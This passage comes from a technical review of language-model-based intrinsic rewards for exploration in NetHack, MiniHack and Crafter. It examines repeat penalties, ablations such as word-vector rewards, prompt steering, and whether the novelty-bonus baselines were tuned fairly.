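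These numbers show how much the choice of feature can matter, but someone had to know to count messages. Henaff and colleagues consider this task-specific prior knowledge. They also cite their earlier E3B study as evidence that count-based bonuses either fail in complex environments or depend heavily on such hand-picked features.

Mu and colleagues ran a larger test with 13 tasks, seven of them in MiniHack, and five seeds per task. They added text to two existing exploration methods. Their L-NovelD keeps NovelD's bonus for states and adds a second one of the same form for messages:

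$$b_{\text{L-NovelD}} = b_{\text{NovelD}}(s_t, s_{t+1}) + \lambda_\ell\, b_{\text{NovelD}}(\ell_t, \ell_{t+1})$$

The message at step $t$ is $\ell_t$. A separate RND network that takes only text as input measures the message's novelty, and the weight $\lambda_\ell$ scales the message bonus.

The other method, AMIGo, trains a second network, the teacher, to set goals for the agent. The teacher earns a reward when the agent takes more than a threshold number of steps to reach a goal, and the threshold rises as the agent improves. The goals in AMIGo are positions, while those in the text version, L-AMIGo, are messages the agent has already encountered.

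The table gives the reward on each MiniHack task, using the interquartile mean, which averages the middle half of the results.

| MiniHack task | AMIGo | L-AMIGo | NovelD | L-NovelD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| River | 0.47 | 1.00 | 0.54 | 1.00 |
| Wand of Death, medium | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| Wand of Death, hard | 0.00 | 0.85 | 0.00 | 0.75 |
| Quest, easy | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Quest, medium | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.97 |
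| MultiRoom, two rooms | 0.25 | 0.82 | 0.64 | 0.81 |
| MultiRoom, four rooms | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| All seven | 0.53 | 0.81 | 0.31 | 0.65 |

All four agents read the messages as input, so the improvement comes from using text in the reward. This helps in the hard Wand of Death task, where the agent has to find a wand, pick it up, choose to zap something, select the wand and aim it at a minotaur that is chasing it. The game displays a message at nearly every stage, from "You see here a wand" to "You kill the minotaur!", so rewarding new messages encourages the agent to move through these stages. However, only 5 to 10 of the roughly 60 messages it encounters are needed for success.

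The results for individual tasks are uncertain with so few seeds. On the hard Wand of Death task, the 95% confidence interval for L-AMIGo runs from 0.00 to 0.90. Mu and colleagues also tuned $\lambda_\ell$ on MiniHack but did not tune the ordinary NovelD reward, so some of L-NovelD's advantage could come from tuning.

As a control, Mu and colleagues replaced each message with an arbitrary number, so that the agent could recognise a repeated message but not read its words. L-NovelD did about as well as before. L-AMIGo did 32% better with the real words across all the tasks, but the version with numbers was still competitive. Mu and colleagues conclude that language helps in these tasks mainly by grouping many different states together. In MiniHack, the game's designers had already done that grouping.

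This benefit belongs in the second bracket, $J(\varnothing, x) - J_{\text{RND}}$, of the earlier sum that separates the language model's judgment from everything else. It should also help Motif and ONI, whatever their language models add.

But text alone wasn't enough. When Mu and colleagues paid a fixed reward for any message, the agents collected easy ones, such as those for walking into the nearest wall, and did worse than agents with no bonus. L-NovelD also performed worse with only its message bonus than with its state bonus as well. Motif and ONI have no bonus for unfamiliar places either, yet they reach deeper levels of the dungeon. This could mean that the language model's judgment helps, since it can rate opening a door above bumping into a wall. But the tasks, the amount of training and the rules for repeats all differ, so the comparison is only suggestive.

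These MiniHack results are also hard to apply to the full game. Mu and colleagues removed numbers and random names from the text and limited each task to 100 distinct messages. They note that L-AMIGo can't handle full NetHack, where the possible messages are unbounded and many mean the same thing. More variety also makes novelty a poorer guide. In the hard Wand of Death task, the message "You have trouble lifting a minotaur corpse" stayed highly novel, although struggling to lift a corpse isn't an achievement.

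### Why ONI's lookup table is nearly enough

ONI's retrieval version performed nearly as well as its trained classifier, even though it looks up the exact text of each message. It needs separate labels for "You kill the newt!" and "You kill the gecko!", and for finds of two and three gold pieces, while the classifier can apply what it has learned from one kill to another. The retrieval version may need many labels, since the collection levelled off at about 70,000 messages in one ONI experiment that stored each message only once.

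The table works because useful messages recur often early on. Once the language model has labelled the message for killing a newt, the agent can earn the reward for it in every later episode. Missing a rare message has little effect because the agent seldom sees it. Zheng and colleagues add that only a small fraction of all possible messages appear early in the game.

Two of their other experiments fit this explanation:

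- They kept only 1% of the language model's labels. The lookup table's performance collapsed, while the classifier's stayed about the same. The table evidently needs labels for many of the common messages, whereas the classifier can fill the gaps from similar ones.
- They changed how the ranking version chose messages to compare. When it stored each message once, common and rare messages were equally likely to come up, and the agent failed to learn. When it stored every occurrence, the agent learned. Zheng and colleagues suspect that the first version had too few comparisons involving common messages, including the blank one, whose rewards matter most.

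The success of the lookup table suggests that these tasks need only a yes or no from the language model for each common message. A person could supply the same labels, although Zheng and colleagues didn't try this. Their word-vector version of ELLM also suggests this, since it did well without a language model's judgment. However, they expect the classifier's advantage to grow when captions are noisier or more varied, because exact repeats would be rarer.

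### Games and robots without messages

It's reasonable to treat the messages as a legitimate input. People learning NetHack rely on them too, and Mu and colleagues note that most video games include some text. Anyone who wants a good NetHack agent has no reason to ignore the messages.

This is a good answer to a charge of cheating, but it doesn't show where the gain came from. If Motif's reward uses the text and a novelty bonus doesn't, comparing them measures the value of the text along with the language model's judgment. A message-based bonus such as L-NovelD would be a closer baseline, but neither the Motif nor the ONI experiments included it. The nearest comparison was an ablation of Motif that gave every message the same value.

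For environments without messages, Zheng and colleagues suggest that a captioning model could supply the text. Klissarov and colleagues hope that better models of images and text will remove the need for captions altogether. Neither group tested its method this way. A captioner would have to recognise events and also describe the same kind of event in the same words each time. If it described one kill as "the goblin dies" and the next as "you slay the goblin", ONI's table would need two labels, and the repeat penalty would treat the kills as different kinds of event.

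Some researchers have trained captioners to replace built-in text, but Mu and colleagues point out that the training descriptions often come from the same kind of source. They also mention concurrent work by Tam, Rabinowitz and colleagues (2022), *Semantic Exploration from Language Abstractions and Pretrained Representations*, which used pretrained models to supply descriptions in realistic three-dimensional environments. That makes it plausible that language can help exploration without a game's own messages.

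A real robot that closes a drawer receives camera images and joint readings, but no text message marking the event. It is unknown how much of Motif's or ONI's advantage would remain on such a robot. The closest evidence so far is SENSEI's success with images of a simulated arm, though it still needed some help from the simulator.

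## What happens when the language model or the repeat penalty is removed or changed?

ELLM and Motif both stop working properly without their repeat penalty, which reduces or removes the reward for an event that has already occurred in the episode. But on the main NetHack tasks, an agent with no language model, whose reward came from word vectors and one human-written sentence, did about as well as Motif and ONI, provided it kept the penalty. The language model's judgment clearly affects what agents do, since they behave differently when its instructions change. It is harder to show that this judgment improves exploration more than the one sentence does.

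### How the repeat penalty works

ELLM pays for each goal once per episode. Motif and ONI also pay for repeats, but the amount shrinks quickly:

$$r^{\text{int}}_t = \frac{r(m_t)}{N(m_t)^z}$$

Here $r(m_t)$ is the score that the method gives the current message, and $N(m_t)$ is the number of times the message has appeared in the episode so far, including this time. Both methods set the exponent $z$ to 3. A message with a score of 1 therefore gives a reward of 1 the first time it appears, 1/8 the second time and 1/27 the third. An agent that repeats this message forever earns about 1.2 in total, while an agent that triggers a hundred different messages with the same score once each earns 100.

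The table compares this rule with others, for a single message with a score of 1.

| Payment for the $N$th occurrence | Total after 10 | Total after 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 every time (no penalty) | 10 | 1,000 |
| $1/\sqrt{N}$ (the usual count-based bonus) | 5.0 | 61.8 |
| $1/N^3$ (Motif and ONI) | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| 1 the first time, then 0 (ELLM) | 1 | 1 |

Cubing the count makes the rule almost as strict as ELLM's and makes variety the main way to earn reward. An agent that endlessly repeats a message with a score of 2 earns about 2.4 in total, less than it would earn from three different messages with a score of 1 each. The count applies to the exact text, so finding two gold pieces, then three, then four earns the full reward each time.

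If every message had a score of 1, the formula would be a novelty bonus for messages, much like NovelD's first-visit rule for states. A rule that mainly rewards variety is itself an exploration bonus, although Klissarov and colleagues describe the counts in Motif as a "mere normalizing procedure". Some of Motif's lead over RND could therefore come from the repeat penalty.

### ELLM and Motif without the penalty

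Du and colleagues removed ELLM's rule against rewarding repeated goals in both Crafter and Housekeep. The agent learned to repeat a small set of easy goals and didn't explore widely. This is to be expected, since an agent standing next to a tree can earn a reward of about 1 for every chop, while making a table takes several steps for the same reward.

The repeat penalty isn't enough by itself in Crafter, since the Novelty control also had it and unlocked fewer than 3 achievements. The penalty can also discourage useful repetition. In the modified game, an agent must chop one tree for the crafting table and another for a wood sword, but the second chop earns no reward. This may be part of why ELLM agents typically didn't learn to make wood swords, though the task also has many other steps. Du and colleagues expected a similar problem in a later test that required chopping four trees in a row.

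Klissarov and colleagues varied the exponent in Motif's repeat penalty on the NetHack score task. Performance was similar over a wide range of values but broke down at zero, where the penalty disappears. Changing the threshold below which Motif ignores a score had little effect.

Their explanation for the breakdown also reveals a weakness in the language model's judgment. The model favoured messages about objects that human players pick up and use, such as armour and weapons. The agent lacked the actions needed to use them on this task, so it got stuck in endless loops, trying to do things it couldn't. The penalty removed the incentive to keep looping, so Motif's success on this task depended on a rule that limited the damage from the language model's mistakes.

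Even a small repeatable reward can trap an agent. In *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory*, Malegaonkar, Patil and Christensen (2026) tested agents that had to find an invisible path across a grid. A step off the path sent the agent back, so it had to remember which steps had been safe. One version added a reward for returning to squares the agent already knew. This reward was too small to change the best strategy, yet the success rates of five networks with memory fell from 14–20% to 2–7%. Adding an exploration bonus, either E3B or NovelD, raised success to 18–62%, about the same as with these bonuses and no distracting reward.

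They did not test language-model rewards, and a novelty bonus isn't quite the same as a repeat penalty. But the problem resembles the one in ELLM and Motif, and in each case a reward that favours new events within the episode solved it.

The same study gives two reasons not to assume that such a rule always helps:

- When the task itself paid agents for progress along the path, adding E3B made four of the five networks with memory worse. A common type of memory network called a GRU fell from 31% to 18%.
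- The benefit depended on the network. With only a reward for success, E3B raised the GRU from 14% to 18%, but it raised a newer design, GatedDeltaNet, from 17% to 63%.

ONI's agents use a GRU, so the repeat penalty might matter more or less in NetHack with a different network. Neither Motif nor ONI tested this.

### ELLM-BoW: word vectors in place of the language model

Zheng and colleagues couldn't run the original ELLM on NetHack, because it would have needed billions of calls to a language model. Their word-vector version, ELLM-BoW (short for "bag of words", meaning that it ignores word order), works as follows:

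1. It splits the current message into words and looks up a ready-made vector for each one. The vectors come from FastText, a method that gives similar vectors to words with similar uses.
2. It adds the vectors together to get one vector for the whole message.
3. It does the same for a goal sentence, which is the sentence of hints from Motif's standard prompt about killing monsters and other ways to raise the score.
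4. The reward is the cosine similarity between the two sums, divided by the cube of the message count.

With $x_i$ for the vector of the $i$th word, $c_t$ for the message and $g$ for the goal sentence, the reward is

$$r^{\text{int}}_t = \frac{1}{N(c_t)^3}\,\cos\!\big(e(c_t),\, e(g)\big), \qquad e(c) = \sum_i x_i$$

For example, "You kill the newt!" should score fairly well because "kill" is close to "killing" and "newt" is probably somewhat close to "monsters". If the agent kills another newt in the same episode, the reward is an eighth as large. Unlike the original ELLM, this version has no similarity threshold, so even a loosely related message earns some reward.

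Zheng and colleagues also tried SentenceBERT, which the original ELLM used, but it slowed training from about 28,000 steps per second to 1,400, even when they stored its results for reuse.

ELLM-BoW performed about as well as Motif and ONI on the four main tasks, including the three where agents with only the extrinsic reward failed completely. It was also competitive when Zheng and colleagues removed the extrinsic reward from every method. But without the repeat penalty, its success rate was zero on all three tasks tested in the ablation.

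ELLM-BoW is more useful as an ablation of Motif than as a version of ELLM. It keeps Motif's messages, repeat penalty and the hints from Motif's prompt, but replaces the language model with a simple sum. Its success suggests that the language model added little beyond the hints on these tasks.

The human-written sentence contains a judgment about what matters in NetHack, and the word vectors come from text, so they carry some knowledge of which words are related. The result therefore casts doubt on the need for a large language model, but not on the value of knowing which events are useful.

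### A constant reward for every message

Giving every message the same score is a cleaner way to remove the language model's judgment. Klissarov and colleagues did this in an appendix to the Motif paper, setting every message's value to 1 and calling the variant "Motif w/o LLM". They tested it along with RND, E3B and NovelD on the game score, the fourth dungeon level and the Oracle, both with and without the extrinsic reward.

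Motif clearly outperformed these baselines on the score task. Some made gains on the fourth-level task when also given the extrinsic reward, but none made meaningful progress on the Oracle task. Klissarov and colleagues conclude that none of the additional baselines was competitive with Motif.

Klissarov and colleagues don't state whether the constant-reward agent kept the repeat penalty, so it is unclear how strongly this result supports the language model's judgment. Without the penalty, the agent could receive a reward of 1 each time it walked into a wall, the same problem that Mu and colleagues saw in MiniHack. A poor result would then show only that the penalty matters. With the penalty, the agent would be rewarded for message variety alone, and its failure would show that variety isn't enough.

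The second reading seems more likely, since the paper describes the run as Motif without the language model's feedback and mentions no other change. ELLM-BoW then helps to divide up the effect. Let $J(\text{LM})$, $J(\text{words})$ and $J(\varnothing)$ be the performance of agents that score messages with a language model, with word vectors, or with a constant, while everything else stays the same:

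$$J(\text{LM}) - J(\varnothing) = \big[J(\text{LM}) - J(\text{words})\big] + \big[J(\text{words}) - J(\varnothing)\big]$$

ONI's results suggest that the first bracket is small on these NetHack tasks. If the constant-reward agent kept the repeat penalty, Motif's results suggest that the second bracket is large. Judgment would then account for much of the gain over a constant reward, but a sentence of hints and word vectors could supply most of that judgment.

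The calculation is rough because the numbers come from different experiments. For instance, ONI's NetHack setup included extra shortcuts for eating, drinking potions, improving skills and casting spells. Nobody appears to have run all three agents under the same conditions.

### Opposite goals and prompt steering

Zheng and colleagues looked for a case where ELLM-BoW would fail and found one in goals that tell the agent to avoid something. They trained agents without extrinsic reward, either to collect gold but not fight or to fight but not collect gold. The two ELLM-BoW agents collected almost the same amount of gold and killed almost the same number of monsters. Of the two ONI agents, one focused on gold and the other on combat.

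The failure was almost inevitable, because a sum of word vectors doesn't show which activities a sentence recommends and which it forbids. "Collect gold but do not kill monsters" and "kill monsters but do not collect gold" contain the same seven words, so their vectors have the same sum. The actual goal sentences were longer and not identical in wording, but both mentioned gold, combat, killing monsters and going down the dungeon. Someone using word vectors could leave out the forbidden activity or subtract its vector, but Zheng and colleagues don't report trying either.

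ONI also had more help than ELLM-BoW, because Zheng and colleagues changed the labels on the sample messages in its prompt to suit each goal. For the combat goal, killing a goblin was labeled helpful and finding five gold pieces unhelpful; for the gold goal, the labels were reversed. The prompt therefore gave the language model the correct answers for typical examples of both activities in the test, while ELLM-BoW received only the goal sentence. The test shows that ONI can follow instructions that ELLM-BoW can't represent, but not that the language model's own knowledge made the difference.

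Motif's steering experiment provides better evidence because its prompt had no labelled examples. Klissarov and colleagues asked Llama 2 to favour agents that collected gold, went down the dungeon or fought monsters, and to reject those that pursued certain other aims. They compared the resulting agents with one whose prompt gave no advice about good play.

| Prompt | Measure | Improvement (95% confidence interval) |
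|---|---|---|
| Favour gold | Gold collected | 106% (64% to 157%) |
| Favour descending | Dungeon level | 17% (9% to 26%) |
| Favour combat | Monsters killed | 150% (140% to 161%) |

All the experiments used the same pairs of messages and changed only the annotations, so the differences between the agents must come from the language model's answers. The repeat penalty and the messages alone therefore do not determine the resulting agent.

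The gold prompt raised the scores of messages about finding gold, of "You hear someone counting money." and of a message about a door that wouldn't open. Klissarov and colleagues suggest that the door message scored higher because there might be gold behind the door. The combat prompt raised the scores of almost any message about fighting, including those for missing a newt, being bitten by a rat and preparing to attack the agent's own dog.

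However, following an instruction to collect gold is different from knowing what is worth exploring. Of the three activities, going down the dungeon is the closest to exploration, and it improved by far the least.

Klissarov and colleagues also take the agent's treatment of its pet as a sign that the language model's values carry over to the agent. Agents trained on the game score killed the pet in 99.4% of cases, compared with 33.4% for agents trained only on Motif's reward. But the score directly encourages killing the pet, so a different reward might reduce the killing even if it didn't reflect good judgment by the language model. The rate for Motif also varied widely, with a standard deviation of about 25 percentage points. The constant-reward agent would be a fairer comparison, but Klissarov and colleagues give no figure for it.

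### Removing hints from the prompt

Motif's zero-knowledge prompt leaves out the sentence of hints, so the language model must infer what counts as good play. When Klissarov and colleagues tested this prompt on the score task using only the intrinsic reward, Motif still performed well, but it did significantly better with the hints.

This is probably the best evidence that a language model's own knowledge contributes something in NetHack. ELLM-BoW needs a goal sentence to compare the messages with, while Llama 2 could supply the goal itself. But some of Motif's reported performance on the score task came from a person naming activities that raise the score.

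"Zero-knowledge" describes the information in the researchers' prompt, not what the model had learned in training. The prompt still named NetHack and asked for its goal. When Klissarov and colleagues prompted Llama 2 about the game, it produced a detailed and mostly accurate account, including the search for the Amulet of Yendor. An older model, FLAN-T5 XXL, described NetHack as a first-person shooter.

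Llama 2's reasoning was less reliable than its general knowledge. In one example, it ranked a message about a staircase leading up and an orcish helmet above one about solid stone. That preference is reasonable because a helmet is useful, but its explanation also included the claim that the staircase could take the player deeper into the dungeon, when a staircase up leads the other way. Klissarov and colleagues present this answer as an example of the model looking ahead, though it also shows that a reasonable preference can rest partly on a mistake.

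Rewording the prompt had little effect on the game score, but it changed how the agent approached the Oracle task. With the standard prompt, the agent learned the trick that rarely took it past the first level. With a reworded prompt that meant nearly the same thing, it learned to go down the dungeon and look for the Oracle, as the designers intended. The annotations can therefore strongly affect the result when a task has few solutions, though the effect is not always predictable from the prompt.

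In Crafter, Du and colleagues' standard prompt for ELLM contained seven example suggestions. These covered six of the ten kinds of sensible goal that earned the agent a reward, so the examples, rather than the language model, might have supplied many of the goals. To check, Du and colleagues tried a prompt with only two examples, though it also had longer instructions and told the model to use its knowledge of Minecraft.

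The share of the model's suggestions that were sensible and achievable fell from 64.9% to 34.1%, and 54.8% of the goals that earned a reward now went against common sense. Yet the agent performed about as well during pretraining as before.

So ELLM doesn't depend on the examples, which counts in its favour. But the result also weakens the link between good judgment and good exploration, since performance held up when most of the rewarded goals were senseless. The repeat penalty may partly explain this, because it lets a senseless goal earn a reward only once per episode. A few such goals might do little harm as long as the useful ones are still available. The Novelty control had far more senseless goals, which could be why it did so much worse. Du and colleagues describe the test as preliminary, and it needs repeating before anyone relies on it.

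Liu and colleagues reported that DLLM kept a lead over Dynalang with random goals, when the language model had no description of the agent's situation. Limits on repeated rewards may also explain part of this result. DLLM rewards each goal only once in each sequence of events that its world model imagines, and it uses RND to reduce the reward for goals that have become familiar over training. Liu and colleagues added the second limit because they expected an agent with constant rewards to repeat skills it had already learned. The random-goal agent probably kept both limits, in which case they may account for some of its lead. A control that drew goals at random from a fixed list would more clearly separate the effect of the language model's knowledge from that of the rest of the method.

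### Larger and smaller language models

If the language model's judgment causes the gain, a better model should produce a better agent. Klissarov and colleagues found this when they annotated the same pairs of messages with the 7, 13 and 70 billion parameter versions of Llama 2. Larger models led to higher success rates in reaching the third dungeon level. On the Oracle task, the agent reached its goal much more consistently with the largest model than with the other two.

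Zheng and colleagues got a different result when they repeated Motif with Llama 3.1. Using five seeds, they found no significant difference between the 8 and 70 billion parameter versions on the score and Oracle tasks. They concluded that the smaller model was good enough to judge messages on these tasks and used it for the rest of their experiments.

The two results needn't conflict. Llama 3.1 is a newer generation, and its smaller version may already distinguish helpful events, such as killing a monster, from unhelpful ones, such as walking into a wall. If it labels the common messages correctly, a larger model has few errors left to correct. ELLM-BoW's success fits this explanation, since it suggests that the useful distinctions in these tasks are simple.

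The choice of tasks could matter too. The Oracle is the only task in both comparisons, and even a reworded prompt led to a different solution there, so the gap between the Llama 2 models on that task may partly reflect which solution each agent found. The gain on the third dungeon level doesn't have this problem, but Zheng and colleagues didn't repeat the comparison on that task. With five seeds, they could also have missed a modest difference.

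In another ONI experiment, Zheng and colleagues tried classifier cut-offs other than one half, and also rewarded the agent with the predicted probability itself. Neither change made much difference on the four main tasks, which suggests that fine detail in the scores adds little. However, the classifier's probabilities moved close to 0 or 1 during training, so the alternatives produced much the same rewards.

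Model size probably matters more in ELLM, where the language model suggests goals instead of judging finished events. Du and colleagues saw worse performance with smaller versions of GPT-3 in early experiments, though they give no figures. DLLM's score in Crafter was 2 points higher with GPT-4 than with GPT-3.5. If the model never suggests a useful goal, the agent may never learn it, as happened with the wood pickaxe in ELLM.

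### Controls that appear to be missing

The Motif and ONI papers don't appear to include a test with shuffled scores, in which the language model's scores are randomly reassigned among the messages. The agent would still see the same messages, receive rewards of the same sizes and face the same repeat penalty, but the scores would no longer reflect what the messages meant. This would be a fairer test than a constant reward, which also changes how many messages earn a reward. The scores should be shuffled separately among common and rare messages, because moving a high score from a rare message to a common one would change how often the agent receives a reward.

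ONI also lacks a constant-reward control. Researchers could create one from its retrieval version by marking every message in the lookup table as helpful and keeping the same penalty. Motif's constant-reward run may already be such a control, but only if it kept the penalty.

ELLM-BoW was not tested with an irrelevant goal sentence, such as one about gardening. If the agent still performed about as well as Motif with such a sentence, most of its success would have to come from the messages and the repeat penalty. If it failed, the human-written hints would explain much of its success. The test with opposite goals can't distinguish between these explanations, because both sentences mentioned the same useful activities.

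## Were RND, E3B and NovelD tested as strong baselines?

Of the three main studies, only Motif tested RND, E3B and NovelD. It tried a wide range of weights for each bonus, so these were serious baselines, but the search may have missed the right setting for NovelD. ELLM tuned its baselines less, and ONI left out all three bonuses. Poor tuning probably doesn't explain the largest gaps between language-model rewards and the baselines, but we don't know how well a good novelty bonus would do on NetHack's deeper levels.

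### What each study compared and tuned

Du and colleagues compared ELLM with RND and APT in their main results and with NovelD in an appendix. They didn't test E3B. NovelD performed about as well as the other novelty methods during pretraining, so using it in the main comparison would have changed little.

In Crafter, they tuned the learning rate, the schedule for reducing random actions, and how often the network updated, using two kinds of agent: Oracle, which earned rewards for sensible goals from a correct list, and an agent without any pretraining. They confirmed that the chosen settings worked broadly well for each method, then used them for all methods.

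This procedure could favour ELLM because Oracle's reward closely resembles ELLM's. Both are zero on most steps and substantial when the agent reaches a goal. RND gives some reward on nearly every step, and that reward shrinks as its predictor learns, so RND may need different settings. Du and colleagues had a similar problem with pretrained Crafter agents, which often unlearned useful behaviour after switching to a task reward. They attributed this to the change in the size and frequency of the rewards. The Crafter search also left out settings specific to RND, such as how fast its predictor learns.

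Even so, better tuning would have to more than double RND's achievements per episode to match ELLM's 6. The Novelty control, whose rewards had much the same form as Oracle's, also stayed below 3, which suggests RND's settings weren't its main problem.

In Housekeep, RND and APT were more competitive when the pretrained agent only suggested exploratory moves to a new agent learning the task, but ELLM still matched or beat them.

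Klissarov and colleagues tuned their baselines more thoroughly. They tried six weights for each bonus, from 0.001 to 10 for RND and from 0.0001 to 10 for E3B and NovelD. For E3B they also tried two values of the small term $\lambda$ that keeps its matrix invertible, and for NovelD two values of the constant $c$ that scales the earlier state's novelty. They chose a weight of 0.5 for RND and 0.1 for the other two. All three weights are well inside the ranges tested, which is reassuring because a best value at the edge would suggest a better one beyond it.

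The Motif paper reports only one final weight for each baseline's bonus, apparently used for all tasks. Motif's own intrinsic weight stayed at 0.1, while its extrinsic weight was 0.1 for the game score and 10 for the other tasks. On the score task, Motif did best when the two weights were about equal. The baselines had an extrinsic weight of 1 on that task, but the search over their intrinsic weights also included 1, so they had a chance to benefit from the same balance.

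No novelty bonus significantly outperformed the extrinsic reward alone on the score task, and none made meaningful progress on the Oracle task. According to the main text, RND had a success rate of zero on the fourth dungeon level, and E3B and NovelD did not improve on RND. This is hard to reconcile with the appendix, which states that some baselines made gains on this task when they also received the extrinsic reward.

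If both statements are right, the gains must have come from the constant-reward agent, which treated all messages alike. That would be important because this agent had no language model. If the gains came from E3B or NovelD, the main text understates what novelty bonuses achieved.

Zheng and colleagues left out RND, E3B and NovelD, saying that none had improved on the extrinsic reward alone in the Motif experiments. That is correct for the fourth dungeon level, one of their own tasks, only if the constant-reward agent produced the gains there. Both papers' claims about novelty bonuses rely on the same set of runs. Those runs lacked some of the shortcuts that ONI's agents had, such as the one for casting spells, so they aren't an exact substitute for new baselines.

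### How much the bonus weight matters

A novelty bonus has to be large enough to affect the agent's behaviour but not so large that it outweighs the task reward. Suppose a task gives a reward of 50 for success and an episode lasts 1,000 steps. A bonus averaging 0.001 per step adds only 1 over the episode, while one averaging 1 per step adds 1,000, so the agent may gain more by wandering than by finishing the task.

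The same weight can have very different effects, because the raw bonuses differ in size. Some researchers deal with this by dividing the bonus by a running estimate of its standard deviation, $\sigma_b$:

$$r_t = r^{\text{ext}}_t + \beta\,\frac{b_t}{\sigma_b}$$

If the raw bonuses have a standard deviation of 0.001, a weight of 0.1 with this normalisation has the same effect as a weight of 100 without it.

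When choosing settings for their study of exploration and memory, Malegaonkar and colleagues collected the weights that the developers of E3B and NovelD had used. The table lists these alongside the weights from the Motif experiments. VizDoom is a simulator for first-person shooter games, Habitat simulates realistic indoor spaces, and MiniGrid is a suite of small grid-based puzzles.

| Bonus | Environment | Weight used | Normalised | Weights tried |
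|---|---|---|---|---|
| E3B | MiniHack | 1 | Yes | 0.0001 to 10 |
| E3B | Habitat | 0.1 | Not given | 0.0001 to 1 |
| E3B | VizDoom | 0.000003 | No | 0.0000003 to 0.0001 |
| NovelD | MiniGrid | 0.1 | No | 0.01 to 0.1 |
| NovelD | NetHack | 100 | No | Not given |
| E3B | NetHack, Motif study | 0.1 | Not given | 0.0001 to 10 |
| NovelD | NetHack, Motif study | 0.1 | Not given | 0.0001 to 10 |
| RND | NetHack, Motif study | 0.5 | Not given | 0.001 to 10 |

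E3B's weight is more than 30,000 times larger in Habitat than in VizDoom. Normalisation may explain part of that difference, but it shows that a weight from one environment is a poor guide to the right weight in another.

The two NetHack entries for NovelD matter most here. Its developers used a weight of 100, while Klissarov and colleagues tried nothing above 10 and chose 0.1. If they normalised the bonus, 0.1 could be equivalent to 100, as in the example above. If they didn't, their NovelD agent received a bonus a thousand times weaker than the one its developers had found useful in the same game. They chose 0.1 from the middle of their range, which is some evidence that the bonus was not this weak, but only if the agent performed clearly better at 0.1 than at the other weights. Since NovelD gave no significant improvement on the score task, the differences between weights there may have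 been mostly noise.

The best weight can also vary within a single suite. *Exploring through Random Curiosity with General Value Functions* (2022) tuned NovelD separately on three kinds of MiniGrid task. For NovelD without episodic counts, the chosen weight was 0.01 for moving through a series of rooms, 0.005 for finding a key in a corridor of rooms, and 0.001 for an obstructed maze. Because 0.01 was the highest weight tried, the best weights may differ by more than tenfold. The learning rate of NovelD's predictor also differed between the tasks. Klissarov and colleagues don't mention tuning that rate, and they used a single weight for tasks as different as raising the score and finding the Oracle.

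Malegaonkar and colleagues raised E3B's weight from 0.03 to 0.1 on the task with the invisible path, using the two networks that had benefited most from the bonus. Success fell from about 22% to zero. Each network had only one short run, but the drop was far larger than the usual variation between seeds. In a separate sweep, a RetNet improved steadily from 30% to 47.5% as the weight rose from 0.003 to 0.03, while a GRU did not. How much a baseline gains from tuning can therefore depend on the agent's network as well as on the bonus.

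They also found that the same weight gave E3B and NovelD bonuses of different sizes. In one version of the task, each step off the path incurred a small penalty. With a weight of 0.03, E3B's bonus was 2.6 times this penalty and NovelD's was 0.3 times. They had tuned the weight only with E3B and reused it for NovelD. Both bonuses still worked here, but studies that tune only one bonus may underrate the other.

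### What the bonus reads and how long it remembers

Tuning a bonus's weight can't fix a bonus that measures the wrong kind of novelty. Klissarov and colleagues don't specify which parts of NetHack's observations their RND and NovelD bonuses used.

This matters especially for NovelD, because its first-visit rule stops working if the count includes the game's clock, as happened in MiniHack. Klissarov and colleagues knew the E3B study that reported this failure, so they may well have avoided the problem.

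RND normally measures the novelty of the state alone, but ELLM's version also included the action. Du and colleagues' modified Crafter had 260 actions, many of them pointless, such as drinking a furnace. When RND reads only the state, its bonus for an unchanged screen soon fades. With the action included, each pointless action can earn a novelty bonus for a while, so the agent may have spent more of its training on them. Du and colleagues don't report a comparison with the state-only version.

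Memory length could also have weakened ELLM's main baselines. RND's memory spans all of training, and APT compares states with a sample from the agent's stored experience, so neither resets when Crafter generates a new map. NovelD and the Novelty control had a memory within each episode, but both performed about as well as RND. Changing the memory length alone was therefore probably not enough to match ELLM. E3B might have done better because its softer count doesn't need exact repeats, but none of these studies tested it in Crafter.

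*BeBold* (2020) directly tested adding an episodic rule to RND. Its method has the same main components as NovelD and appears to be an earlier version of it. An ablation on MiniGrid kept RND's bonus but gave it only for states new in the episode. This helped RND solve two tasks, but it still failed on harder versions that the full method solved. Motif's agents also had a rule against repeats, so RND with an episodic rule would have been a fairer baseline than plain RND. NovelD was the closest baseline to this, provided that its first-visit rule worked as intended.

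### The NetHack task where RND did better

On the easiest staircase task, where the agent only has to reach the second dungeon level, Motif learned faster than RND, but RND's final performance was better.

The most likely reason is that this task needs little guidance. In *The NetHack Learning Environment*, Küttler, Nardelli and colleagues (2020) found that trained agents reached the staircase in about 50% to 80% of episodes, depending on the character. They note that the game sometimes places the staircase near the starting position. An agent can then find it by chance, receive the reward and learn to look for staircases in harder maps. After that, the language model's knowledge that stairs are useful adds little.

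This explains why RND could catch up but not why it finished ahead. Motif's agent seems unlikely to have been distracted from the task, even though Motif keeps rewarding kills and gold while RND's bonus fades over training. After weighting, the staircase was worth 500, while a message that scored two standard deviations above the average was worth 0.2 the first time it appeared. Klissarov and colleagues offer no explanation. The result deserves a follow-up because it suggests that Motif's advantage may be largest when the agent almost never finds the reward by itself.

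The number of seeds matters more here than on the tasks where RND failed completely. The main experiments used ten seeds, and the plots show standard deviations, which for ten seeds are about one and a half times as wide as a 95% confidence interval for the mean. Two bands could therefore overlap even when the difference is real. Zheng and colleagues plot confidence intervals instead, so a narrower band in their paper doesn't necessarily mean that their agents were more consistent.

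RND's success rate was zero on the third and fourth levels, so there is little doubt that Motif did better under the same conditions. But ten failures don't prove that RND can never learn the task. If RND succeeded in a quarter of all runs, there would be about a 6% chance that all ten runs would fail, and a 24% chance with only five runs.

Klissarov and colleagues also tested a modified version of the Oracle task, changing the success condition to block the trick that had let Motif finish without going deep into the dungeon. With the intrinsic reward alone, Motif performed only slightly better than the baselines. It did better when it also had the extrinsic reward, although its success rate was lower than on the original task.

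### Had novelty bonuses already failed on NetHack?

Earlier evidence supports the claim that novelty bonuses are of little use in NetHack for some tasks, but not for all of them. It therefore only partly supports the defence that more tuning in the Motif and ONI comparisons would have wasted computing time.

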